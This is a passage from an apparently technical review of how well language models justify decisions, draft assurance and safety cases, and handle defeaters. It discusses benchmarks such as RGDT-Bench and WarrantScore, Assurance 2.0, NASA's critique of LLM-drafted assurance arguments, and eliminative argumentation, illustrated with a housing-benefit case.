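*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which tested answers based on retrieved Canadian case law, estimates that between 8% and 29% of claims were hallucinations. These hallucinations included misapplied legal tests and rulings attributed to the wrong document. The range is wide partly because a statement absent from the retrieved documents may be a harmless conclusion or piece of context. For one model, about 42% of the unsupported statements were harmless in this way.

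### Right decisions with incomplete reasons

A decision usually needs several supported claims and a correct way of combining them. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, tested this with 452 cases of four kinds:

- policy questions, such as whether a buyer can reclaim value added tax;
- contract questions, such as whether a clause requires the return of confidential documents;
- questions about eligibility under administrative regulations;
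- basketball transactions that had to comply with the league's collective agreement.

Every case came with its facts and rules. Zhao and colleagues also presented the contract and basketball cases with misleading extra passages and within longer documents, for a total of 904 prompts. Six open-weight models answered each prompt 16 times, producing 86,784 responses.

Zhao and colleagues call everything a response states to connect the rules and evidence to its decision its "warrant", a broader use of the word than Toulmin's. For each case they prepared one or more reference justifications. A language model extracted the claims from each response without seeing the references, and a fixed program then made five checks:

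- rule use: each judgment about a condition rests on the rules that govern it;
- condition: the response judges every required condition, and judges it correctly;
- evidence: the supplied material supports those judgments;
- aggregation: the response combines all the required judgments in the prescribed way;
- outcome: the final decision is correct.

A response r has a complete warrant if it passes all five checks against at least one reference justification w:

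Complete(r) = there is a w such that Rule(r, w) AND Condition(r, w) AND Evidence(r, w) AND Aggregation(r, w) AND Outcome(r, w).

The main results come from the 17,280 responses in the test set.

| Model | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with an incomplete warrant | The same, ignoring aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
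| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Mean | 69.4% | 40.2% | 35.7% |

The weakest model raises the mean considerably; without it, an average of about 33% of correct decisions would have an incomplete warrant. The models that answered best also had the fewest incomplete warrants, so the closed frontier models, which Zhao and colleagues did not use to generate responses, might do better. But even the best model tested left out or misstated some required ground in one of every four correct decisions. Failures of rule use made up the largest share, 36.4% when each incomplete response counted equally.

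A warrant can be incomplete but still sufficient. In one contract case, the answer was negative if the contract contradicted any of three conditions. A model judged all three correctly, found one contradicted and answered "negative". That reasoning is valid, but the response failed the aggregation check because it didn't mention the other two conditions when it drew the conclusion. Dropping this check lowers the mean only to 35.7%. That figure still includes some sufficient justifications, because the condition check requires a judgment on every condition, even those that don't affect the decision.

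The distinction matters more for refusals than for approvals. An applicant must meet all three requirements to qualify for the housing benefit, so an approval has to establish each of them, while a refusal can rest on one failed requirement. An office may still want a refusal to cover the others. Otherwise, an applicant who corrects her proof of income may learn only afterwards that her proof of residence is also inadequate.

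The original prompts did not include an instruction to cover every condition, but adding one changed little. The mean share of incomplete warrants fell from 40.1% to 38.1% when the models answered in free prose, and to 38.8% when they filled in fields for each condition, its evidence and its role in the decision. An argument-graph template may therefore do little by itself to bring out missing reasons. Moghaddam's rule coverage could help more, because it gives the validator a list of required subclaims, whereas these models had to identify the conditions themselves.

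### Do evaluators notice the missing reasons?

Zhao and colleagues then asked 18 existing evaluators to score the responses without access to the reference justifications. Fifteen were general language models with detailed instructions, and three were reward models, which developers train to score the quality of answers. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen complete response and s⁻ that of a randomly chosen incomplete one, then

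AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

An evaluator that guesses scores 50%, and one that ranks every complete response above every incomplete one scores 100%. On responses with correct decisions, the best of the 18 evaluators scored only 57.26%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, scored 55.99%. Its score rose to 70.54% when the set also included responses with wrong decisions, but those always count as incomplete, so an evaluator can gain points just by recognising a wrong decision.

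In one of the regulation cases, the evaluators missed a guess in the model's reasoning. An applicant's eligibility depended on whether a parent had received treatment for a disability and would probably have been discharged from the army because of it. The file recorded only that the father had served and had lost a leg. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged" and concluded that there was not enough evidence to decide. The conclusion was correct because the file didn't mention treatment, but the judgment about discharge was a guess. Three evaluators put the probability that the reasoning was complete at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98.

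Zhao and colleagues improved detection of incomplete warrants by training a 9-billion-parameter model on their completeness labels. It scored 69.24% on correct decisions, compared with 58.87% when the same model was trained on the same responses to predict whether the decision was correct. At the threshold they chose, the version trained on completeness labels detected 33.56% of the incomplete warrants, missing about two out of three, and wrongly rejected about 16% of the complete ones. The test cases were new but came from the same four kinds of task as the training cases, so a benefit office would probably need its own labelled examples.

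The automatic labels are reasonably reliable. Three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority judgment matched the automatic label for 87.08% of them. Replacing the automatic labels with the human ones changed the share of incomplete warrants by less than two percentage points for each kind of task.

### Can a model write the warrant?

Instead of searching for unstated reasons, we can have a model write them down for a person to judge. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in 2024, in work separate from *VERITYGATE*. Two experts accepted 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants and 45.5% of those written by people. An acceptable warrant had to fully explain the link between the reason and the claim, avoid triviality, and state something that must hold for the claim to follow. GPT-4 is now old, and the low figure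 for people suggests that the task is hard for anyone.

Writing out the warrant can expose a weak argument. Mori and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who rejects a paper because many studies have already examined its topic. The unstated warrant is that journals and conferences should not accept papers on well-studied topics, and few editors would agree with that if they saw it in writing.

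Their method, WarrantScore, applies this idea to the assessment of peer reviews. For each claim cₙ with evidence eₙ, a language model writes a warrant wₙ. A second model decides whether the warrant is acceptable, and the system allows up to three attempts. A third model then rates its plausibility from 1 to 4, which the system converts to a value V(wₙ) between 0.25 and 1. A claim without evidence gets zero. The score is

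WarrantScore = (the mean of V(wₙ) over all claims) × (the number of words in the review).

An earlier measure, SubstanScore, differs from WarrantScore only in counting every claim with any evidence as 1. On 50 reviews in which people had marked the claims and evidence, WarrantScore had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of how well the reviewer supported the claims, compared with 0.70 for SubstanScore. On 509 other reviews, where a program had marked the claims and evidence, the correlation with ratings of objectivity was 0.27 for WarrantScore and 0.25 for SubstanScore.

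The improvement is weaker evidence for warrants than it appears. Review length alone correlated with the human ratings at 0.77 and 0.33, so it did better than WarrantScore on the larger set. When Mori and colleagues replaced the plausibility ratings with random numbers, the typical correlation on the smaller set was still 0.79. On the larger set it fell to 0.19, which suggests that the ratings helped there.

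The method also gives a claim the maximum score if the model fails three times to write an acceptable warrant for it. This default keeps WarrantScore consistent with SubstanScore, but it would be wrong for a benefit office. When nobody can explain why a document supports a claim, an official should examine the link more closely.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) provides a test closer to law. A model extracted the citations from court judgments and stated why the judge had used each one. Annotators found about 80% of these reasons correct. The model could draw on the judge's own text, whereas a model drafting a new decision has to supply the reason itself.

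Plausibility is also a poor test for many warrants. "Payslips show all the income of a person with one employer and no other earnings" is a sensible general statement that any judging model would probably rate highly, but it does not establish that this applicant has only one employer. The graph needs that fact as a separate claim with its own evidence.

### Turning the warrant into a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 applies Rushby's rule that every reasoning step should be deductive, and it adds the missing premise as an explicit side-claim. In the housing case, the step becomes

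(the payslips show a mean of €1,520) AND (the payslips show all of her income) IMPLIES (her mean net income is €1,520).

A reviewer can now ask what evidence the office has for each premise. The inference to the top-level claim also needs a side-claim, because meeting the three listed requirements guarantees that the applicant qualifies only if the list is complete and no other rule disqualifies her.

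*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an invented safety case for an advanced AI system. One claim is that the system's developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover the stages of that response, but they establish the seven-day limit only with the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. Without that side-claim, a reviewer might add up the three durations and overlook any time between them.

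Steps from evidence to a claim remain inductive, because a test or document can make a claim likely but cannot guarantee it. A side-claim is still useful in these steps. In the same safety case, a successful test of the shutdown procedure supports the claim that the procedure works, provided the side-claim that the test resembled real conditions is true. Barrett and colleagues add the possible objection that staff may not follow the procedure under pressure, which casts doubt on the side-claim but not on the test result.

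Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One of the measures they discuss compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The result is near zero when the evidence would look the same whether the claim is true or false. For example, the payslips give almost no support to the side-claim that they show all of the applicant's income, because her first employer would issue the same payslips whether or not she worked evenings in a café.

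A tax record that lists only one employer would be better evidence. Suppose that 95% of applicants without other income would have such a record, and so would 20% of those with other income, because some employers do not report their staff. The measure is then

(0.95 − 0.20) / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.65.

These percentages are invented. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, in most cases, rough grades such as low, medium and high, because people rarely know the actual probabilities.

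### The cost of deductive steps

The method adds work because every side-claim needs support. Anyone who argues that a system is safe by going through a list of hazards has to show that the list is complete. An office would have to do the same for its list of requirements, and would need proof from each applicant that she has no other income.

An argument with more premises can also fail in more places. If a conclusion needs n independent premises and each is true with probability p, all of them are true with probability pⁿ. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of their safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about the future. But the uncertainty exists whether or not the premises are written down. An argument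 that omits the applicant's possible second job is just as likely to be wrong about her income, and the reader is less likely to notice.

An office could reduce the work by preparing patterns of standard side-claims for common kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing such patterns separately, so that experts can review them once and authors can reuse them. A pattern for payslips might include the side-claims that they cover all employers, fall within the right three months and show net pay. The validator could then reject a graph that used payslips without these side-claims, but it could not check whether the side-claims were true.

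For unfinished arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side-claim that amounts to "something missing here". It makes the step deductive in form but has no evidence, so it reminds everyone of the gap. A labelled assumption could do the same in Moghaddam's graph. However, a drafting model could hide a gap with a similar side-claim, such as "If the payslips show €1,520, then her income is €1,520", which makes the step deductive merely by restating it. Gupta and colleagues' requirement that a warrant should not be trivial would exclude this side-claim, but applying that requirement takes judgement.

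A more fundamental objection is that people seldom argue deductively. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that steps in current assurance cases are often inductive, and they accept such steps while a system is in development. Murugesan and colleagues describe the arguments the method produces as "predominately deductive", which leaves room for exceptions. The approach is also not yet common among practitioners. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, and at most two of them named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a case.

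Legal reasoning is especially hard because, as Verma notes, it often proceeds by analogy. Suppose a tribunal has ruled that a houseboat counts as a home for housing benefit, and an applicant lives in a caravan on a permanent pitch. The office can make its argument deductive by adding the side-claim that a caravan resembles a houseboat in every respect that matters to the rule. The argument is then valid, but the whole legal question is now whether the side-claim is true, and no document in the file can prove that. The side-claim still gives the applicant or the office something definite to contest, for example by arguing that the tribunal relied on the houseboat's permanent mooring and that a caravan can be towed away.

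## How well do language models draft assurance arguments?

Language models can quickly write an assurance case in the right form, but nobody has yet shown that they can write a sound one for an unfamiliar system. Researchers have tried four main methods: a simple request, a pattern that the model fills in, a search through project documents, and assembly from a library of reusable arguments. All the tests concern engineered products, not benefit decisions. No published test appears to use a frontier model released in 2026, so the results come from older or smaller models.

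### From a bare prompt to a pattern

The simplest method is to ask a model for a safety case without giving it any documents or examples. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (Odu, Belle and Wang, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The case covered the component of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, that predicts where other road users will go. The prompt only named the component and asked for a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

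An assurance case pattern gives the model more guidance. It is an argument with placeholders where the details of a particular system belong, and engineers derive it from earlier successful cases. The method has five steps:

1. People choose a pattern that suits the system.
2. They rewrite its diagram as text in a fixed format, which states each element and its placeholders.
3. They give the model this text, an explanation of the notation, a description of the system, and an example of another pattern with the case that somebody made from it.
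4. The model fills in the placeholders and repeats elements where necessary, for example once for each safety requirement.
5. People review and correct the draft.

*SmartGSN* (2024) describes an online tool that uses this method with GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. The tool is meant to speed up first drafts, which users then refine.

The pattern below is a simplified illustration. The assumption and the requirement in the last column come from the Apollo study.

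| Element | Pattern | Filled in for Baidu Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | {Component} meets its safety requirements in {environment} | The trajectory prediction component meets its safety requirements on highways and at intersections |
| Context | Description of {component} | The component predicts the future positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians |
| Assumption | {Assumption about the environment} | All obstacles act independently |
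| Strategy | Argue over each of the {number} requirements | Argue over each of the four requirements |
| Goal, once per requirement | {Component} satisfies {requirement} | The component reliably predicts obstacle movements at intersections |
| Solution, once per requirement | {Test results} for {requirement} | Results of integration tests at intersections |

The pattern makes it harder to forget a type of element, but it doesn't ensure that the content is correct. For example, it requires an assumption, but not a true one. The assumption that obstacles act independently is doubtful because drivers and pedestrians react to one another, especially at intersections, where the requirement in the table most depends on it.

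Odu and colleagues compared the bare prompt with a prompt that contained the pattern, the example, the notation rules and information about Apollo. They ran each version five times and used three measures, each running from 0 to 1, to score how closely the drafts resembled a 38-element safety case they had written themselves.

| Average similarity to the human-written case | With pattern, example and system information | Bare prompt |
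|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU, the overlap of short word sequences | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The difference is large, but it mainly shows that a model matches a text more closely when given more of the material behind it. The human-written case followed the same pattern, and the longer prompt included system information that the researchers had prepared while writing that case. The two prompts also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't identify which kind of help mattered. A draft with a different but equally sound structure would have scored badly.

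The human-written case was not a reliable standard either. Apollo's developers had not reviewed it. The researchers had no access to driving or simulation data and assumed that nobody had observed any faulty behaviour. One of their requirements limits the average error in predicted positions to 0.001 metres, an unrealistic precision for predicting where a pedestrian will walk. A draft that corrected this requirement would have scored lower on similarity to the human-written case.

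### Do the drafts connect the right elements?

A comparison of wording alone ignores the links that form the argument. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) measured both wording and links. They used 217 cases written by GPT-4o but only seven written by people, drawn from two earlier studies led by Sivakumar (2024) and Odu (2025).

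To compare two cases, a program pairs each human-written element with at most one machine-written element, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If H is the set of human-written elements and M the set of pairs, then

node recall = |M| / |H|.

The program then looks only at links between paired elements. Precision, P, is the share of the model's links that also appear in the human-written case. Recall, R, is the share of the human-written links that the model reproduced. The link F1 score combines them:

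F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a person drew four links between the paired elements and the model drew five, two of which match the person's, precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4, and F1 is about 0.44.

| Source of the cases | Human-written | Written by GPT-4o | Node recall | Link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar's 2024 study | 2 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Odu's 2025 study | 5 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o reproduces the content of assurance cases more reliably than their structure. The figures for content are weaker evidence than they look, because they report no minimum similarity for matching a model's element to a person's. Without a minimum, node recall depends only on the number of elements, so a model that writes at least as many as the person gets a perfect score. The average similarity of the matched pairs was only 0.04 in the first set and 0.11 in the second.

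The lengths of the cases fit this explanation. In the first set, the human-written cases averaged 11.5 elements and GPT-4o's averaged 16.2, so GPT-4o's cases had enough elements to match nearly every human-written one. In the second set, GPT-4o's cases averaged 17.1 elements and the human-written ones averaged 24.2, a ratio of 0.71, which is close to the reported recall of 0.75.

Poor pairing would also lower the link score, because a sensible link between two wrongly paired elements counts as an error. The published GPT-4o cases contained only the text of the elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the links in a separate step. The scores of 0.18 and 0.50 are a reason to check the links in a drafted graph carefully, but they do not measure how often a model draws a wrong link when it writes the whole graph at once.

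Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained classifiers to tell machine-written cases from human-written ones, and report an F1 score of about 0.94. The test set contained 61 machine-written and 11 human-written cases, so a program that always answered "machine" would have a precision of 61/72 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 score of about 0.92. The improvement is clearer in accuracy, since the best classifiers got about 70 of the 72 cases right and always answering "machine" would get 61.

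Even that improvement may have little to do with the quality of the arguments. Of the collection's 46 human-written cases, 39 came from a set about drones in which each case covers a single requirement. The GPT-4o cases each cover a whole product and use a different notation. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise the subject or the format.

### Drafting from a company's own documents

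In a third method, the model searches for the evidence itself. It works as an agent, meaning it can use tools and choose its next step based on what it finds. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* on a product covered by the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements.

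The product, PATROLIoT, uses sensors and a camera to detect wildfires. Its maker, Catalink, may assess the product itself under the Act, but it then has to find the evidence for each requirement among design documents, test reports and internal records. The system drafts a case as follows:

1. A program divides the documents into passages of 3,000 characters, with some overlap, and indexes them by meaning.
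2. The agent receives one requirement from the Act and a short description of the product.
3. It writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to improve the next query. It can also search for exact words or file names.
4. When it judges that it has found enough, it writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, with references to the sources.
5. A program repairs any errors in the format of the output.

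Under its instructions, the agent must state gaps in the evidence and wait for the user's confirmation before saving anything. The researchers ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, a 2025 model with downloadable weights, locally so that Catalink's confidential documents did not go to an outside service. A benefit office would have similar reasons to keep applicants' files on its own computers.

The agent produced 70 cases for seven requirements. Of their 356 evidence items, 307 (86.2%, or about 4.4 per case) named a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues make clear that this figure measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether it is correct. Tracing it may also take some work, because only 22 of the 42 different sources had a file extension, such as ".pdf", in their names.

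The paper treats the 49 items without a source as useful signs of missing documentation. Some may be, but an item would also lack a source if the document existed and the agent failed to find it. Distinguishing the two cases would require a second search or someone who knows the files. Moghaddam's validator would reject these items either way, because it accepts evidence only from authorised sources.

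The study also reports an accuracy of 0.88 for a separate program that judges whether one statement supports another. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the drafts. The researchers trained the program, a version of the older language model BERT, on statements from 40 of the generated cases. They then tested it on 24 pairs of statements from an independent auditor's records on the same product, and it judged 21 pairs correctly. When they trained it on the few available audit records instead, its accuracy was 0.54.

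Another comparison tested whether the company's documents helped. On a 30-pair version of the test, the checker scored 0.83 after training on the agent's cases and 0.70 after training on examples that the same model wrote without the documents. The difference is four pairs. The researchers did not compare the drafts themselves with human-written cases, or with drafts produced by a simple prompt or by an ordinary search without an agent.

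The study's expert rating also concerns the checker. Catalink's product owner, a co-author of the paper, judged whether the words the program highlighted explained its decisions. The best version averaged 3.06 out of 5, and the product owner agreed with only 41.7% of its decisions, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.88 on the auditor's records.

The study shows that a model small enough to run locally can search a real company's scattered files and return cases with mostly traceable evidence. Nobody graded the drafts or measured the time, so it is unknown how many of the 70 cases an assessor would accept or how much work the drafts saved.

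### Assembling a case from reviewed parts

The fourth method gives the language model much less freedom. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of "theories", which are reusable templates for parts of an assurance case. The method is part of CLARISSA, the set of tools that also translates claims into logic.

A theory contains a general claim with its subclaims and side-claims, and lists the evidence its user must supply and the known defeaters. Like a pattern, it has placeholders, but it also includes its own justification and conditions for its use. Varadarajan and colleagues compare a theory to a function in a computer program, which a programmer defines once and can then call by name.

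Before using a theory, the author has to establish any side-claims or subclaims listed in the theory as preconditions. Afterwards, the required evidence must be present, and the objects, properties and environment in the new case must match those in the theory. The author must also refute each listed defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Bloomfield describes a research tool that assembles cases from such theories. The user gives it the top-level claim, the structure of the system, the available evidence, the possible defeaters and the theories to use. The tool represents these in a logic language and connects them into a case, which it returns as a diagram and a text summary. It can also identify evidence the case does not use. Language models have only a supporting role in this approach.

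The payslip pattern from the housing-benefit case could become a small theory if it also listed the defeater "the applicant has another employer". Somebody would then have to answer that defeater before the draft could go ahead.

With this method, reviewers can concentrate on whether each theory is valid and applies to the case, rather than on the rest of the argument, which Bloomfield calls "knitting". However, somebody must write the theories, and a mistake in one would recur in every case that uses it. Bloomfield also says reviewers might find theories hard to understand. Varadarajan and colleagues illustrate the method with an example but give no error rates or working times, so its advantage over free drafting is inferred from its design rather than measured.

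### NASA's objections

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for scientific evidence to support such uses. They found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed that models generate arguments or parts of arguments, six that models look for defeaters, and four that models translate parts of arguments into formal terms, with some works proposing more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the method worked.

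Four works quizzed the model. One group asked 13 questions about assurance notation, such as whether a parent element can have several children, and set six small tasks, such as drawing a goal with two subgoals. The answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. Even a model that knows the notation perfectly may also be unable to argue that a particular aircraft is safe.

Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce fragments of arguments, or defeaters, that people had already written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have been reproducing its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and Graydon and Lehman question whether they are worth replicating. Approving a real aircraft system involves many activities, set out in standards such as DO-178C, that the papers seldom mention.

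Other studies compared models or prompts, usually by how closely the output matched a human-written example. Such a comparison can identify the best of several methods, but even that method may not be good enough. Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of the studies showed an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

They also doubt the expected savings. Six of the 14 works gave cost as a motive, but most of the cost of an assurance case comes from gathering data and thinking, so a model that writes the text mainly saves typing. Somebody also has to check the draft, which is a different task from writing it, and nobody knows how well people do it. Automation might also make the necessary thinking harder and tempt people to skip it.

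Bloomfield adds that the struggle to write a case can be valuable because it forces engineers to understand their system. British nuclear regulation treats the safety case partly as a way to demonstrate such understanding. Similarly, a benefit official who has to write "the payslips show all of her income" may be more likely to ask whether that is true than one who approves the same sentence among 14 other nodes.

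Graydon and Lehman also argue more generally that language models reproduce patterns without regard for truth and so will struggle with unusual cases. This argument has become less convincing, because the best models of late 2026 can solve many problems that have no close precedent in their training data. But their criticism of the tests does not depend on this argument, because a more capable model still needs a test that can show whether its safety arguments are sound.

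### What have newer studies answered?

The Cyber Resilience Act study largely avoids the problem of leaked examples because Catalink's documents were confidential. It also uses a real product instead of a textbook example. The Apollo study partly avoids the leakage problem because its human-written case was new, although much of the information about Apollo was public. Ikhwantri and Marijan reused cases from earlier studies, so leaked examples could still have affected their results.

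Two of the three studies each cover a single product, and none had independent experts judge whether the arguments were sound. None measured how well people find mistakes in a draft or compared total working time with and without the model, so the objections about supervision and cost remain unanswered, as they were in 2025.

A wider review found similar weaknesses. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) covers 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, from a search that ran to May 2026. Fourteen concerned assurance cases and defeaters. Nine relied mainly on prompting, two relied mainly on retrieval, and three were discussion papers. Across all 90, tests often used public or small examples.

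### What would a convincing test need?

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a test for medical devices that would avoid many of these faults. It would use confidential or newly built examples and compare the model's output with expert analyses. It would measure coverage, correctness, the number of duplicates and unsupported claims, and reviewers' effort. The test is still a plan, with no results yet. A test of assurance cases could follow the same plan with a few additions.

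The systems would have to be new to the model and come from several fields. At least two experts should independently write a case for each system, because two sound arguments can differ, and comparing their cases would show how much variation is normal. Other experts, who do not know which cases a model drafted, should then judge whether each claim and link is sound, so that a draft no longer loses points for having a different structure.

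The researchers should also plant faults in the files. In the housing-benefit case, they could remove the clerk's note of the passport check. A good draft would then show the applicant's identity as unverified, while a bad one might cite the application form instead. The researchers could also replace a test report with one for an older version of the product, or add a document that contradicts the main claim. Because they know where the faults are, they can count how many the draft reveals. Some files should have no planted faults, so that a model can't succeed by reporting gaps everywhere.

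Such a test needs many faults to give a precise answer. If a system catches all n of them, and the cases are independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at 95% confidence. Thirty faults without a miss would leave open a miss rate of 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the researchers would need about 300.

Working time should include everything people do:

total time = preparation + drafting + checking + correction.

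A fast draft may save little time if writing is a small part of the work. In an invented example, a case takes 50 hours by hand, 40 for analysis and finding documents and 10 for writing. If a model does all the writing but its draft needs six extra hours of checking, the total is 46 hours, a saving of 8%. An agent that finds documents reliably could save more, because it would also reduce the 40 hours. In the Apollo study, people analysed the hazards and gathered the system information before GPT-4o wrote anything, and the total time should include that work.

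The test should compare experts who use a model with experts who work alone and with experts who have good patterns and checklists. Graydon and Lehman suggest the last comparison because a checklist may provide much of the same help at lower cost. The researchers could then take the case away and ask the experts in each group which assumption would overturn its conclusion if false. If those who used the model did worse, they would have saved time partly by gaining less understanding of the system.

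## How are the remaining errors found?

A graph can pass every automatic check and still rest on a misread payslip or leave out a relevant exception. To find such errors, people or language models have to look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Engineers call such a reason, once recorded, a defeater. A solver can then calculate which claims survive the defeaters in the graph, but it can't come up with the defeaters itself.

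### Three kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) distinguishes defeaters by the part of an argument they attack. In the housing-benefit graph, a defeater could attack the claim that the applicant's mean net income is €1,520 a month, the three payslips, or the step from the payslips to the claim.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Her tax record shows €1,720 a month |
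| Undermining | The evidence | One payslip belongs to another employee with the same name |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | She may have a second employer |

Even with the undercutting defeater, the payslips may be accurate and the claim may be true. If the office then finds that a café pays her €200 a month, it has a rebutting defeater, because her income is €1,720.

Some authors use only two kinds. Bloomfield and Rushby call it undercutting whenever the evidence is too weak to justify the confidence placed in a claim, so they would probably count the payslip with the wrong owner as undercutting too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly distinguishes reasons for doubting a claim from reasons for believing its opposite. The finer division is more useful to an official because each kind calls for different work. She has to compare the payslips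 with the tax record, replace the wrong payslip, or ask about something no payslip could show.

### Eliminative argumentation

Most assurance cases collect support for a claim. Their authors are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Eliminative argumentation starts from the doubts instead. A claim deserves confidence only to the extent that somebody has removed the reasons for doubting it, an idea that Goodenough and colleagues trace to Francis Bacon. The method has four steps:

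1. List counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might be invalid, and conditions under which each inference would fail.
2. Resolve each doubt with evidence or argument, or break it down into more specific doubts.
3. Stop when further doubts are no longer credible.
4. Record the doubts that remain, and decide whether they matter enough to justify more work.

Their example is the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs with no user errors. The analysis leads to six specific doubts.

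| Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed a design that is not the current one | Undermining | Resolved |
| The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Resolved |
| The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Resolved |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Resolved |
| The users in the trials were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
| The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

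In this method, a successful test counts as evidence only once somebody can name the doubt it removes. If only the device's designers took part in the trials, error-free logs are weak evidence that ordinary users can use the device without errors.

The method depends on a complete list of doubts. Goodenough and colleagues treat the possibility of an overlooked design error as another undercutting defeater, which records the possibility but doesn't identify the error. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, call eliminative argumentation "a contrary approach to assurance, favored by some". Their framework keeps the positive argument and attaches defeaters to it. This suits a benefit decision better, because the office must state why the applicant qualifies as well as which objections it has dismissed.

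BlackBerry QNX used the eliminative approach for the 2018 certification of its operating system, after several earlier assurance cases in GSN and in a probabilistic notation. The company believes the approach makes an assurance case more honest because it allows doubts about the argument's structure as well as its evidence.

Some doubts remain however long the search continues. Barrett and colleagues take three categories of such doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby: doubts about the logic, the evidence, and steps that are logically valid but unsound in the context of use. They add contextual doubt, which comes from outside conditions the developer does not control. In the housing case, the applicant's employer could change her hours next month. No document in the file can show whether that will happen, so an official has to accept the risk or set a date for another check.

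### Can one number express confidence?

Goodenough and colleagues summarise the state of an argument as x|y, where x is the number of doubts resolved and y the number identified. The keypad claim has 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". This notation is not a fraction and does not mean the claim is 67% likely to be true.

The count gives every doubt equal weight. If the office added ten trivial doubts to a case at 4|6 and resolved them all, the count would become 14|16, but the two open doubts would be as serious as before. An author could also raise the count by splitting one easy doubt into five. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the total, y, is not very informative and pay more attention to the number of doubts that remain open (y − x, which is 2 in both cases).

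*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. Researchers disagree about whether it adds any. Some hold that resolving a doubt only returns the argument to its state before the doubt was raised. Others hold that the argument deserves some credit for surviving a challenge. The second view is more plausible if the challenge was a serious attempt to refute the argument, but x|y does not show whether it was.

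Other methods calculate a probability for the top-level claim. In a typical version, an analyst estimates a probability for each of the lowest elements and sets further parameters for the links, and a program combines them. One number is easy to compare with a required threshold, and the analyst has to state how sure she is of each part. But the result also depends on how the premises are related. Suppose that a conclusion needs seven premises, each with a probability of 0.95. If they are independent, the probability that all seven are true is

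0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

If they all stand or fall together, it is 0.95. If no two of them ever fail at the same time, it is

1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65.

The same seven estimates therefore allow any answer from 0.65 to 0.95, even if each premise's estimate of 0.95 is correct. Several premises in a benefit file often rest on the same document, so independence is a poor default assumption.

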